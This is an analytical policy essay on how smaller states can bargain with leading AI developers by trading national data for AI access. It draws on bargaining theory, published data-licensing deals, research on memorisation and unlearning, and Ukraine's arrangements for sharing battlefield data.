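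Scarcity matters because the leader pays for how much the data improves on the best substitute, not for how good the data is. The trailing state loses one point for every two the substitute gains, and once the substitute is worth 85, the leader owes nothing beyond the swap. A ministry with money to spend on its data should therefore add whatever a substitute lacks, such as later outcomes for the patients in its scans. More scans of the same kind may not raise the price at all. As the last column shows, the trailing state also gains from a better open-weight model, even one it never uses.

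Nash assumes that each side knows what the other wants, but a trailing state cannot see what other data the leader has, and the leader has a reason to exaggerate it. If the state knows only that the substitute is worth between 70 and 90, the right payment could be anything from 7.5 paid to the state to 2.5 paid by it. Nash also assumes that neither side can harm the other without its consent. Washington can do so, for instance by restricting the chips on which a state runs its open-weight model. If such a threat reduced the trailing state's outside option from 40 to 20, its share of the deal would fall from 57.5 to 47.5.

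Payment in money is easier to calculate, but governments may prefer payment in kind. In Nash's example of barter, Bill gives Jack four objects worth 8 to Bill and 9 to Jack, and Jack gives Bill three objects worth 4 to Jack and 20 to Bill. Most of the joint gain comes from Jack's three objects, because Bill values them far more than Jack does. A trailing state should look for the same mismatch in what it requests. If Washington allows it, using a new cyber model on release day may be worth a great deal to a country under attack and cost the developer little. Thousands of free chips cost the developer about as much as they are worth to the state, so asking for them uses up bargaining power without increasing the joint gain.

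### Patience, deadlines and a second bidder

*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) describes the negotiation itself, which Nash did not. It uses two models in which the sides take turns making offers. In one they settle because they prefer an earlier deal, and in the other because the talks might collapse. When the pressure to settle is very slight, both models give Nash's result.

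The less patient side gets a smaller share of the gain. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) shows that when offers follow each other quickly, one side's share approaches the other side's discount rate divided by the sum of the two rates. A discount rate measures how much less a benefit is worth for each year of waiting. Suppose the leader's rate is 10 per cent and the trailing state's is 30 per cent, because it is at war or has an election coming. The trailing state then gets 10/(10 + 30), or a quarter, of the gain of 35. It ends up with 48.75 instead of 57.5 and has to add 1.25 to the plain swap.

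Fixed costs of delay can be worse for the weaker side. If each side loses a constant amount for every round without agreement, the one that loses less gets all or nearly all of the gain, even when the difference is small. Real negotiations are unlikely to be this extreme, but a ministry that hires 200 people to prepare its data before agreeing on a price gives the developer a reason to wait.

Data that reaches a developer after a major training run has begun may be of little use until the next one, so a state should find out when a run is due to start and make its offer some months earlier.

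In the model of Binmore and colleagues, with equally patient sides, a rival developer's offer helps the trailing state only if it is worth more than the state already expects from the leader. In the original case the state expects 57.5, so the leader can ignore a threat to leave for a rival deal worth 55. If the rival offers 62, the leader has to match it and keeps 83, which is still better than the 70 it would get without a deal. A negotiator who replaced the 40 in Nash's formula with the rival's 55 would wrongly expect 65. The 40 belongs in the formula because the trailing state keeps using its open-weight model while it negotiates, whereas it can get the rival's 55 only by ending the talks.

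That result assumes that a party must hear one more offer before it can leave. Binmore and colleagues report that in fast deals over the telephone, where a party can leave as soon as the other refuses its offer, a threat to go elsewhere works only some of the time. In either case the threat must be believable, and Washington would not believe a NATO member that threatened to sell its combat footage to Beijing.

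A second bidder also sets a minimum price for the exclusive licences that FAI recommends. If a Chinese developer would pay 12 for its own copy, a state that grants an American company exclusive rights gives up that 12, so it should ask for at least 12 more than it would for a non-exclusive licence. The American side should agree only if shutting out its rival is worth the extra cost. Exclusivity may be worth more to the government than to the company, in which case the government ought to pay for it.

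### What developers have paid for data

Published licensing deals give some idea of what developers will pay. Everything-PR (2026) lists more than 40 publishers' agreements but warns that, for most of them, the figures are not confirmed by both parties. PYMNTS's *Amazon to Pay NYT Up to $25 Million for AI Licensing* and *Major AI Training Data Deals (2020–2025)* report other deals.

| Seller and buyer | Reported price | Average per year |
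|---|---|---|
| Reddit and Google | about $60 million a year | about $60 million |
| News Corp and OpenAI | more than $250 million over five years | more than $50 million |
| News Corp and Meta | up to $50 million a year for at least three years | up to $50 million |
| New York Times and Amazon | $20–25 million a year | $20–25 million |
| Axel Springer and OpenAI | $25–30 million over three years | $8–10 million |
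| Shutterstock and Apple | $50 million | unknown |
| Wiley and an undisclosed buyer | $23 million | unknown |

These sums pay for more than training data. News Corp also lets OpenAI use its articles to answer users' questions, and a publisher that signs a licence is less likely to sue. A state with secret records has no similar threat to make, because the developer has not already copied them. But it has an advantage over a newspaper, because nobody can collect its records from the internet.

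The News Corp agreement partly exchanges data for access. The journalist Emma Roth, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI would pay in cash and in credits for its own technology. Credits probably suit a developer better than a state, because they cost the developer less to supply than their list price. A government should value them at what it would otherwise have spent, and account for the risk that an export control could suddenly make them useless.

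Most owners of data have not sold any. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, says in The European's *AI firms are paying millions for journalism* (2026) that licensing for training is still largely limited to famous news sources and companies such as Getty Images that can assemble huge collections. But Media and the Machine's *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026), which lists 91 deals, mentions an AI company that bought a database of dog barks. Quartz (2026) finds that prices differ by orders of magnitude. The size of the market is also uncertain. Quartz cites one estimate of $3.59 billion for all AI training datasets in 2025, and another of $4.8 billion for dataset licensing alone.

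Even the largest of these deals would be modest for a country. At Reddit's price, a state of ten million people would receive $60 million a year, or $6 per inhabitant. That would cover the $31 million of daily cyber testing in the earlier example, but only a small fraction of a frontier training run. A state that wants only ordinary use of a model could take the money and buy access. Data is more useful for obtaining things that money alone may not buy, such as early testing or guaranteed capacity in a shortage, and no published licence gives a price for those. In such a negotiation, the prices in the table serve mainly as a minimum, because a state should not accept access that is worth less to it than the cash a developer would pay.

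### China's data exchanges

China has tried to create public markets that set prices for data. By January 2025 it had 39 working data exchanges with products on offer, 14 more than a year earlier, according to CTILS's *A Preliminary Discussion on International Rules for Data Trade*. CTILS expected data sales in 2024 to exceed 160 billion yuan (about $22 billion), of which a little over 30 billion would pass through or be on record with the exchanges. That would leave about four fifths of the trade in private deals, whose prices outsiders cannot see.

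The exchanges now want foreign data and customers. In May 2026 the state-owned Shenzhen Data Exchange signed a memorandum with Zetrix AI, a Malaysian technology company, to build a data trading platform between China and the countries of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc. The platform would handle data on trade, finance, manufacturing, farming, tourism and government. Zetrix AI puts all Chinese data sales in 2025 at about 50 billion yuan, less than a third of the CTILS figure for the year before, though it may be counting only sales through exchanges. Estimates that differ this much are little help to a buyer or seller looking for a market price.

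So far the two companies have agreed only to study whether an exchange in the region is feasible and legal. AsiaGlobal Online has described strict Indonesian controls on data in particular sectors, and Malaysian rules that require consent and a domestic copy before data is exported. Governments are trying to make transfers easier. MDDI, Singapore's digital ministry, reports that a Singaporean legal institute and the Shenzhen exchange have produced a joint guide to complying with both countries' laws. In November 2026, CNA's *Singapore-China ties* reported that ASEAN's digital ministers were expected to endorse a draft guide to contracts for moving data between the bloc and China.

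A data exchange suits ordinary commercial data better than the kind a state would trade for frontier AI. Many sellers offer similar road-traffic or shipping records, so a going rate can emerge, but there is none for the only complete cancer registry in a region. A state that listed its registry would also be selling it for cash to any buyer who met the price, when it might have wanted AI access from a particular developer instead.

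CNA's *China wants to trade data across borders as AI fuels demand* (2026) notes that China's data exchanges still face questions over ownership, valuation and governance. The chairman of the Shenzhen exchange has acknowledged a shortage of high-quality data and the lack of a mechanism for sharing profits, according to Asia Fund Managers. China's "trusted data spaces", which the South Korean newspaper ETNews described in August 2026, avoid part of the problem by letting a company keep control of its industrial data while named users work with it for a set purpose and period. But someone still has to decide who owns the data. Farm records, for example, may come from the farmer's fields, the tractor maker's sensors and the ministry's inspectors, and all three could claim a share of the price. Until a government settles such claims, buyers will offer less to allow for the risk. A buyer that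 sees a one-in-five chance that a court will cancel the licence before it can use the data should offer at least a fifth less.

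## Keeping leverage after the data has been used

A trailing state gets its best terms before the leader trains on the state's data. Training stores what a model learns in its weights, which the leader keeps even if it never sees the data again. If the leader later withdraws the access it promised, the state cannot take back what the model has learned.

### What a model keeps

*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) explains that a trained model's weights hold statistical relationships, most of them broad patterns, rather than a database of documents. A model can also memorise particular passages. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B generated all 304 pages of the first Harry Potter novel from a short piece of its opening, with a 99.2 per cent match. The same procedure failed on *Sandman Slim*, another novel in the training data. Some estimates put the share of training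 text that models memorise at 0.1 to 10 per cent, but each depends on the model and the extraction method.

Memorisation of individual records matters most to a state that has promised its patients confidentiality. A state loses bargaining power mainly because the model learns general patterns from the data. A model trained on ten million health records may be unable to reproduce any of them but still predict which patients will react badly to a drug, which is the ability the developer wanted the records for.

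Demanding deletion does not solve the problem. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, point out that nobody can find and delete one example in a model's weights as they could in a database. The dependable method is to train a new model without the data, which could cost a billion dollars or more for a frontier model.

Cheaper "unlearning" methods adjust the finished model, but they often hide information without removing it. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, used such a method to make a model unlearn the Harry Potter books, then reversed the effect in fewer than ten steps of further training. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) reports that a simple program can still read the supposedly forgotten data from the model's internal signals. *Forget What Comes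 Next* (2026) proposes a newer method, but states that passing today's tests does not prove the information is unrecoverable. A state can ask for proof that a developer has deleted its files, but no existing test can prove that the model has lost what it learned from them.

### The obsolescing bargain

Economists call this a hold-up problem. One party makes a contribution it cannot take back, and the other then demands better terms or defaults.

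The classic case is foreign investment in mining. A government that wants a mine offers the foreign company low taxes. Once the company has paid for shafts, a railway and a port, it cannot move them. The government can then raise taxes, because the company will keep digging as long as it covers its running costs. The American economist Raymond Vernon described this pattern in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), and it became known as the obsolescing bargain.

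A trailing state that trades data for access is in the mining company's position. It may be weaker, because a mining company still has engineers and customers that the government needs, while a state that has handed over its only archive may have nothing left to withhold. The developer can also be at risk if it builds a data centre in the country before it receives any data, because the government can then demand more.

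Economic models of such investments suggest that a party that fears hold-up will contribute too little at first, but that contributions can grow as both sides gain more future business to lose. A state and a developer could likewise start with a small exchange and expand it.

Dividing an archive into equal parts is a poor way to keep leverage, because each extra part helps less than the one before. If the constant b in the scaling law is 0.3, as in the earlier example, the second of ten equal parts removes about 19 per cent of the error that more data can remove. The tenth removes only 3 per cent, so the threat to withhold it is weak. The state should hold back a different kind of information. It could supply heart scans first, then the patients' later outcomes once the leader has delivered part of the access.

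### Stocks, flows and a single point of control

A stock dataset is a finished body of data, such as a collection of genomes, that the owner can hand over or let someone use once. A data flow keeps producing new material, so the user has a reason to return. guywj argues that lasting leverage requires both a flow and a single institution that controls access to it. Factory sensors produce a constant flow but have no single owner. A national archive does have one, but the owner loses its leverage after the sale because there is no new data to offer.

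Continuous production is not enough if new data looks much like the old. Britain's National Health Service creates records every day, but guywj thinks a frontier developer could learn so much from one bulk training run that it might not miss the updates for years. Most diseases change slowly, so for many medical questions a continuing supply of new records gives a national health service little more leverage than a fixed archive would. It has more leverage where treatment changes quickly, as with a new drug or an epidemic.

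Leverage also depends on what the owner would lose by cutting off the data. Steckler and Winter-Levy (2026), in *Ukraine’s AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand*, argue that a state that relies on a much stronger partner cannot credibly threaten to withhold everything. But it can arrange its contributions so that the partner would lose something by leaving. This seems the more realistic aim for most trailing states, since few could withstand a complete break with their AI supplier.

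### Leverage at each stage of training

Pre-training gives the owner the least leverage. It happens in the developer's own data centres, so the data usually has to go there. The developer could then use its copy for the next model too, with only a contract to prevent it. If the owner somehow kept the only copy, it would regain some leverage whenever the developer trained a new model from scratch. Even then, the developer could have the old model write training material for the new one.

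A developer can more easily do fine-tuning on the owner's premises. Each new base model may need another round of fine-tuning, so the developer may have to return to the owner. guywj warns that this dependence may fade as base models improve, and general models have already overtaken some specialised protein-design programs.

Retrieval leaves the documents with their owner, who can refuse further searches. But the developer can record what each search returns. Suppose an archive holds a million documents and the model makes 10,000 searches a day, each returning five documents at random. The developer will have seen about 63 per cent of the archive after 20 days and 95 per cent after 60. Real users repeatedly request the same popular documents, which slows the copying, but the owner should still limit the number of searches and forbid the developer from storing the results.

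Retrieval gives a data owner leverage over a leading nation only if that nation's government or customers outside the owner's country need the answers. If a country's own lawyers are the only people who use a model to search its court rulings, closing the archive hurts them more than the developer.

Feedback from deployment, such as doctors' corrections to letters that a model has drafted, can be the hardest data to replace, because it shows which mistakes the developer's next version should avoid. Ending the service would stop this feedback but also deprive doctors of the tool. A state does better to keep the records on its own servers from the start, so that it can withhold the corrections while its doctors continue to use the model.

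### How fast data ages

The faster data loses its value, the sooner a leader needs new data. If a dataset loses 10 per cent of its remaining value each year, a leader that receives it once and stops providing AI access after two years still has 81 per cent of the benefit (0.9 × 0.9). If the dataset loses 60 per cent a year, the leader has only 16 per cent (0.4 × 0.4). Both rates are illustrative.

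Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2021), in *Time Dependency, Data Flow, and Competitive Advantage*, measured how quickly posts on the discussion site Reddit lose value as training data. They trained a small version of GPT-2 on 100 megabytes of posts from one date and tested how well it predicted the next word in later posts. They then worked out how much fresh text would have given the same result. If 50 megabytes of fresh text did as well as the original 100, the old text had lost half its value.

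The last column of the table applies these rates to the earlier bargaining example, in which the state's data raised the value of the leader's model from 70 to 100 and an equal split of the gain left the state with 57.5. When the two sides renegotiate two years later, the leader still has part of the extra 30. At a loss of 10 per cent a year, it keeps 24.3, so it has 94.3 without a new deal, compared with 70 the first time. If the other figures stay the same, the joint gain from a new deal is 145 − 94.3 − 40 = 10.7, and the state ends up with 40 + 5.35, or about 45.4.

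| Data | Value lost per year | Benefit left after two years | State's share of a renewed deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, history | 0.4% | 99% | 42.6 |
| Reddit, all topics | 8% | 85% | 44.8 |
| Illustrative slow rate | 10% | 81% | 45.4 |
| Reddit, world news | 21% | 63% | 48.1 |
| Illustrative fast rate | 60% | 16% | 55.1 |

Without a deal, the state has 40. An owner of slow-ageing data therefore gets very little from a second negotiation, while an owner of fast-ageing data gets almost as much as in the first.

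An average rate of decline can hide sudden drops in the value of data. Political posts from October 2012 kept most of their value until 2015, then lost much of it as the next American presidential election approached. Combat footage may likewise stay useful for months until one side introduces a new kind of jamming. A state cannot plan its negotiations around these drops, but it can avoid being locked into a long contract at a low fixed price when one happens.

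The Reddit rates are also a poor guide to large archives. A companion paper, *Time and the Value of Data* (Valavi, Hestness and colleagues, 2022), proves that in a changing field even an unlimited amount of old data is worth only a limited amount of fresh data. Larger datasets lose a larger percentage of their value as they age. A rival with a modest supply of recent data may therefore do better than the owner of a huge old archive.

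Data ages faster when an opponent is trying to make it useless. In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) trained a program on a year of Android apps to recognise malicious ones. Its F1 score, which combines how many malicious apps it catches with how often its warnings are right, fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. This result does not fit in the table because it measures the program's score rather than the data's value, but it is probably a better guide to combat data than Reddit is. guywj writes that a model trained on drone footage from 2023 is materially less useful against the electronic warfare of 2025, but gives no rate of decline. A defence ministry could estimate one by training a small model on last year's footage and testing it on this year's.

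### Keeping the data at home

An owner that wants the developer to keep coming back must first stop it from copying the data. Training the model where the data is stored prevents copying, and Ukraine requires this for its combat images. The developer sends a training program and a starting model, the owner runs them on the data, and the developer receives the trained weights. The developer cannot resell the data or reuse it for its next model without returning, but it keeps everything the trained model has learned.

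A contract that forbids copying the data may not cover the weights of a model trained on it. Lemley and Cooper report that a German court found in November 2025 that ChatGPT contained a copy of copyrighted song lyrics, while an English court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not a copy of its training images. They expect American courts to recognise a copy only where a work is easy to extract from the model. Lemley has represented AI companies in several such cases. If their prediction is right, copyright will not protect most of what a model learns, so the contract should state who may use the weights and for what.

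The weights can also leak some of the records. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) tested this with 10,000 mathematical documents from their training data. They gave each model the first 32 tokens of a document and sampled ten continuations. An ordinary model trained on the documents reproduced 1.6 per cent of them almost word for word, their own design 0.7 per cent, and a model that had never seen them 0.1 per cent by chance. Their design therefore leaked about 60 documents in 10,000 beyond chance. An owner of mathematics texts could accept that rate, but a health ministry could not accept it for patient records. Small languages may also be more exposed. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that, among similar languages, models tend to memorise more from those with less text.

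Secure hardware is useful when the data owner and the developer do not trust whoever runs the computers. A protected area of the chip keeps the data encrypted in memory. The chip sends the owner a signed statement identifying the program it has loaded, and the owner releases the decryption key only if that program is one the owner has approved. The same protection can cover the developer's weights, which may persuade the developer to bring a closed model to a foreign ministry. However, it does not prevent the approved program from sending out the trained weights. Attackers may also get around the protection by exploiting flaws in the chip or clues known as side channels, such as how long a calculation takes.

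In federated learning, a central server sends one model to several owners, such as hospitals. Each hospital trains it on its own records and returns only the changes to the parameters. The server averages the changes and begins another round. The changes can still reveal something about the records, and whoever runs the server gets the finished model. Shi and colleagues note that developers have rarely used the method for language models because synchronizing the participants takes substantial resources and the results are worse. The method adds little to each owner's leverage, since a model trained by fifty hospitals would lose little performance if one of them left.

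Differential privacy protects individuals by capping the influence of any one record at each training step and adding random noise, so that the finished model would be almost the same without any particular patient. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) examined the effect of training GPT-2 this way on a set of clinical notes. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, fell from about 52 before training to between 27 and 33 with differential privacy, so the model learned a good deal about clinical writing. But it predicted the notes it had trained on hardly any better than notes it had never seen.

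The loss of quality varies. *PrivMedChat* (2026), which built a medical chatbot this way, found no significant difference on two measures of text quality between its best privately fine-tuned model and an ordinary one, though on another test its private models chose the most common answer too often. Google's *VaultGemma* (2025), a language model trained with differential privacy from the start, showed no detectable memorisation but performed worse than models trained without it. A health ministry has good reason to insist on the method, but it does not preserve the ministry's leverage, because the developer still gets the medical knowledge without the traces of individual patients.

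The owner can also check everything that leaves the system. It can release only weights and test scores, limit the size of files, and plant invented records to see whether the finished model repeats them. These checks can stop a developer from taking the raw data. They work much less well on weights, because a model with seven billion parameters fills about 14 gigabytes at two bytes each, and nobody can read from those numbers what the model has learned. As the attempt on *Sandman Slim* showed, failing to extract something from a model does not prove that the model doesn't contain it.

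### Controlling the weights as well

With all these methods, whoever takes the model's weights also gets its new abilities. To prevent that, the data's owner has to keep the trained model on its own servers and let the leader send it questions. The owner can then end the service whenever it likes. But the leader could still collect enough answers to train its own model, and few developers would leave their best closed model with a foreign government.

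A possible compromise is for each owner to train a separate module on its own data. In Shi and colleagues' design, every owner starts from the same public model, and the modules they add are then joined into one model without anyone pooling the data. The combined model scored 41 per cent higher on average than the public one. Removing the module trained on news made the model worse at writing news but had little effect on other tasks.

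The owner would have the most control if it kept its module at home while the leader ran the rest, but distance makes this impractical. The model has 32 layers and may need the module at each of them for every token it writes. A 50-millisecond round trip to the owner's country at each layer could add 1.6 seconds per token, or about 17 minutes for an answer of 650 tokens. The module therefore has to be in the same place as the rest of the model, and if that is the leader's data centre, the leader holds a copy.

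The leader can also build a model in a way that lets it switch off a single source later. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added removable modules during pre-training and directed material on subjects such as virology and cybersecurity into them. With a module removed, a model behaved much like one that had never been trained on that subject, at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Ghosal and colleagues did the same for single sources, treating each of about 6 million Wikipedia articles as a separate source in a model with a billion parameters. When they switched off an article, the model lost most facts that appeared only in that article but kept those it could learn or infer from others.

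The last result limits what an owner can gain by withdrawing its data, because the model keeps whatever other sources also support. Neither method has been tested on a model of frontier size. The developer also controls the switch, so the owner must rely on its word or on an enforceable legal guarantee. *Policy-Masked Private Experts* (2026) comes closer to letting outsiders check. It adds private modules to a 30-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family and produces records that an auditor can inspect. In its tests, no unauthorised request reached a private module. But this protection fails if someone has compromised the computer, and it does not stop authorised users from copying the answers.

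### When restrictions lead to substitutes

Restricting access to data gives the leader a reason to find a substitute. Steckler and Winter-Levy favour Ukraine's approach but warn that if Kyiv restricts access too aggressively, its partners may invest in alternatives.

This risk depends on how fast the data ages. Suppose a leader pays 10 a year for data and could build a substitute for 45 (the figures are again invented). If the data loses 10 per cent of its value a year, replacing what has aged costs 4.5 a year, so the substitute saves the leader 5.5 a year and pays for itself in about eight years. If restrictions such as slow local computers and long security checks cost the leader another 5 a year, the substitute pays for itself in just over four years.

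If the data loses 60 per cent of its value each year, the leader would have to spend 27 a year to keep the substitute up to date. This is more than the 15 it pays for the state's data even with the restrictions, so it has no reason to build a substitute. Restrictions are therefore most dangerous for owners of slow-ageing data, who have the strongest reason to want them because they can sell the data only once.

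An owner whose data goes out of date quickly can strictly limit copies of the raw data but still provide good computers for training on site and let the leader take the trained weights away, because the leader will soon need newer data anyway. The owner should keep the weights only if they are dangerous in themselves, for instance because an enemy could use them to learn how the owner's drones choose targets.

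An owner of data that ages slowly gains little from elaborate controls over who holds it, beyond protecting people's privacy. Since it cannot take the data back once a model has been trained on it, the owner would do better to ask for something in return that the leader cannot take back. If a developer fine-tunes an open-weight model on a country's health records, the health ministry can ask for its own copy of the trained weights, delivered at the same time as the developer's. The developer could still refuse to help with the next version, but the ministry's hospitals could keep using the one they have.

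## Ukraine's exchange of battlefield data for AI cooperation

Ukraine's combat footage suits this kind of trade unusually well because it goes out of date quickly and one ministry controls the official archive. Since 2025, Ukraine has opened parts of its data to Britain, Germany and Denmark in return for help with drones and research. The British agreement of August 2026 has the most detailed published terms, which do not include access to a frontier model.

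### From drone designs to a training platform

Ukraine had a huge amount of battlefield footage before it had a policy for trading it. The Japan Times (2024) reported in December that OCHI, a non-profit system that gathers video from more than 15,000 drone crews, had collected 2 million hours since 2022.

The first exchange with Britain, in June 2025, focused more on building drones than on training AI. Ukraine agreed to supply "technology data sets" from the front to British production lines so that British firms could design and build drones quickly, according to ASDNews' *Front Line Drone Technology to Fuel UK* (2025). The agreement runs for three years. Speed matters because drone designs in Ukraine reportedly change every six weeks, according to C-UAS Hub.

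Two American companies then made their own arrangements with Kyiv. In July 2025 Swift Beat, led by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, agreed to supply hundreds of thousands of AI-enabled drones at cost, according to the OECD's *Ukraine and Swift Beat Partner to Mass-Produce AI-Enabled Military Drones* (2025). The agreement was for drones rather than data, though Swift Beat may learn a good deal from the missions they fly. In January 2026 the data-analysis company Palantir helped Ukraine open the Brave1 Dataroom, a secure environment for training military AI. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom* describes its first contents as ordinary and thermal images of aerial targets, such as the Shahed attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. Only Ukrainian developers can use the Dataroom. More than 100 companies were using it by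 June, according to the ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*.

Ukraine made its offer to allies on 12 March 2026. Reuters reported in *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026) that foreign governments and companies had already been asking for the data. Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, announced a government resolution setting up what ArmyInform's *Ukraine Becomes the First in the World to Open Access* (2026) calls a new format of cooperation between the state, Ukrainian companies and foreign partners. In April, Fedorov said that German partners would get data from DELTA, the Ukrainian army's main battlefield software, and from other military systems. Nordmo reported in *Får digital tilgang til russisk våpenteknologi* (2026) that Ukraine added TrophyLab in June, which gives partners digital information about captured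 Russian weapons.

On 24 August President Zelensky and Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, signed the agreement on Avengers AI Labs, the Ukrainian defence ministry's platform for training AI on combat images. Both governments call Britain the first foreign partner to join, which seems to conflict with the earlier German announcement. Livingstone (2026) explains in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that Ukraine had shared combat data with allies before but had never let a foreign country use the system on which it trains its own models. In late September the British defence ministry invited companies to propose projects. Averre (2026) reports in *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* that ninety-two applied and twelve were accepted.

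Denmark followed on 18 November, when its Defence AI Centre received access to train its own systems. Ukraine and Denmark also signed a letter of intent on AI and data for defence (Singsit, 2026, *Ukraine, Denmark agree on defence AI cooperation, Avengers Labs access*).

### Where the images come from

Most of the images on Avengers Labs come from DELTA, a system that combines drone video, satellite images, sensor readings and troop reports into one picture of the battlefield. The military-technology group Aerorozvidka began developing it in 2015, and by August 2025 every level of Ukraine's forces used it. When a drone hits something, the crew uploads the video, and specialists at Brave1, the government's defence-technology programme, check the result. Averre reports that the monthly count of hits rose from about 105,800 in January 2026 to 257,264 in October, so the supply of new video has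 grown fast.

Avengers Labs contains about five million frames in which annotators have marked tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones. At 25 frames a second, five million consecutive frames would last under 56 hours, so the value must lie mainly in the choice of frames and in the annotation. The ministry says private companies would find it virtually impossible to build anything similar.

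The ministry has used the images to train a detection system that now processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. United24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI* put the number at roughly 50,000 in the spring. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, the system detects 70 per cent of all enemy targets in real time, by day and night. This is a useful result if correct, but the ministry gives no false alarm rate and does not explain how it identified the 30 per cent that the system missed.

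### What a partner can do there

A foreign partner needs an agreement with Ukraine before it can use the platform. Government resolution No. 310, adopted on 12 March, gives foreign defence bodies access under a treaty or a separate access agreement. It excludes Russia and several other groups of states, including those under certain EU arms restrictions. According to *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector*, a summary of the resolution by the Ukrainian law firm Asters, companies apply by letter and the ministry has 30 days to review each application. The ministry checks for sanctions and for Russian links among owners and managers. An approved company then signs a non-exclusive licence.

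Developers write the code to train and test their models, and the platform runs it on the images. Yurii Myronenko, the ministry's inspector general, told United24 Media that developers can train on the data but cannot copy or extract it, and that outside firms audit the platform's security every year. The ministry also removes identifying details and delays the release of new footage to protect soldiers in the field. It has not published the length of the delay. If drone designs really do change every six weeks, a two-month delay would make the data far less useful to a company building interceptors than to one training a model to recognise tanks.

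Ukraine may have more control over the trained model than the ban on copying suggests. The resolution counts AI models developed in the project as military goods, and Asters notes that sending such goods abroad requires a permit from Ukraine's export-control service. If officials apply this rule to a British company's model, Kyiv could let the company train it and still decide whether it may leave the country. This power would be worth more than control over the images, because the model is what the company wants. But Ukraine could refuse permits only rarely, since no company would invest in training there if it expected to lose the model.

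### What Ukraine gave and what it got

| Agreement | What Ukraine gave | What Ukraine got or was promised |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, June 2025 | Front-line technology data for British factories | Higher drone production for its forces |
| Palantir, January 2026 | Combat data for an environment built on Palantir's software, open only to Ukrainian developers | A secure place for its companies to train models |
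| Germany, April 2026 | Data from DELTA and other military systems | Technology cooperation |
| Britain, August 2026 | Training on Avengers Labs for approved companies and researchers | Help from British universities, researchers and technology companies, and joint projects |
| Denmark, November 2026 | Training on Avengers Labs for the Danish Defence AI Centre | A letter of intent on joint technology projects |

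Ukraine's commitments in these agreements are more definite than its partners'. Britain can count how many companies have trained a model, but it would be hard to show that Britain had failed to "back Ukraine" with its universities. The signed *Joint Declaration of Intent*, published by the UK government, also states that it creates no legal obligations.

Under the declaration, the two governments plan to develop and test models together and set up "secure data and compute pathways". That phrase may mean that Ukraine will get British computing power, but the text names no amount. Companies will work on military problems that both governments have chosen. Universities will study autonomy, the testing of AI systems, cyber security and synthetic data. Ukraine should watch the work on synthetic data carefully, because good synthetic combat footage would be a substitute for its own.

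Neither the declaration nor the British press statement mentions access to a frontier model. Britain could not have promised it, since American companies own the best models. Ukraine may not have wanted it from this agreement. Software that recognises a tank has to run on a small chip inside a cheap drone, which is too small to run the largest models. For this work, engineers, chips and money are more useful to Ukraine than a frontier model.

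The first projects have served British needs at least as much as Ukrainian ones. According to the Prime Minister's Office, three British start-ups (Sintela, Mind Foundry and Skyral) are taking part in pilots. One pilot uses Ukrainian data to turn buried fibre-optic cables into sensors that detect intruders. Its first site will be a British defence base, and airports, prisons and railways may come later. Another is for exploring low-power AI chips for drones and robots, which could help both countries.

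Ukraine has received much more in arms than in AI support, but it is unclear whether its data influenced the arms supplies. Around the time of the August agreement, Britain allowed the missile-maker MBDA to release classified information so that Ukraine could assemble SCALP long-range missiles. In the week Denmark joined, Burnham promised a £260 million package that included more than 1,000 strike drones. Averre's title calls such returns "cashback", but neither government has said they were given in exchange for data, and Britain was arming Ukraine long before Avengers Labs opened to foreigners. Only one sum for AI has been published. RBC-Ukraine reported that in March 2026 Britain committed £500,000 to a team of experts who would help Ukraine's forces use AI.

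Several important terms are missing from the public record. The British documents do not state who owns a model that a British company trains on Ukrainian images, whether Ukraine gets a copy, or whether the company may sell the model to a third country or adapt it for civilian use. On intellectual property and export controls, the declaration refers only to each country's laws. It adds that the two governments will share the results with trusted allies "by mutual agreement", which would give Kyiv a veto if the text were binding.

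The individual licences probably settle some of this. Under the resolution, each must state where and for how long the company may use the platform, whether it pays, and who is liable if it breaks the rules. Ukrainian companies pay nothing, but neither government has announced what British companies pay. If they also pay nothing, Ukraine is relying on cooperation it cannot enforce. It would do better to require its own copy of every trained model.

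### The footage on sale in Virginia

Companies may be able to get Ukrainian drone footage from a US supplier instead of from Kyiv. In June 2026 Enabled Intelligence, a data-labelling company in Virginia, announced that it was adding more than half a million hours of the footage to its library, according to DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* (2026). The company has already labelled aircraft, vehicles and activity on the ground, so customers can start training models immediately. It offers the footage to approved users in the United States, Ukraine and NATO countries.

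Peter Kant, the chief executive of Enabled Intelligence, would not name the sources of the footage. The price and terms are also unknown. Many groups in Ukraine handle such video, including army units, drone makers and private archives. OCHI alone had four times as much by the end of 2024, but there is no public evidence that it supplied the company.

The source of the footage would show how much control Kyiv has. If the defence ministry licensed it, the ministry let an American company hold and distribute the kind of material that British companies may not even download. If someone else supplied it, the ministry controls its own platform but not the market. Either way, American buyers now have another supplier, so Ukraine can ask for less in return.

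Enabled Intelligence's customers make this worse for Ukraine. In 2025 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the American government, gave the company a data-labelling contract worth up to $708 million over seven years. The work supports Maven, the Pentagon's best-known programme for finding targets with AI. The company has the Ukrainian footage and already works for the part of the American government most likely to want it, though Kant did not say which agencies use it.

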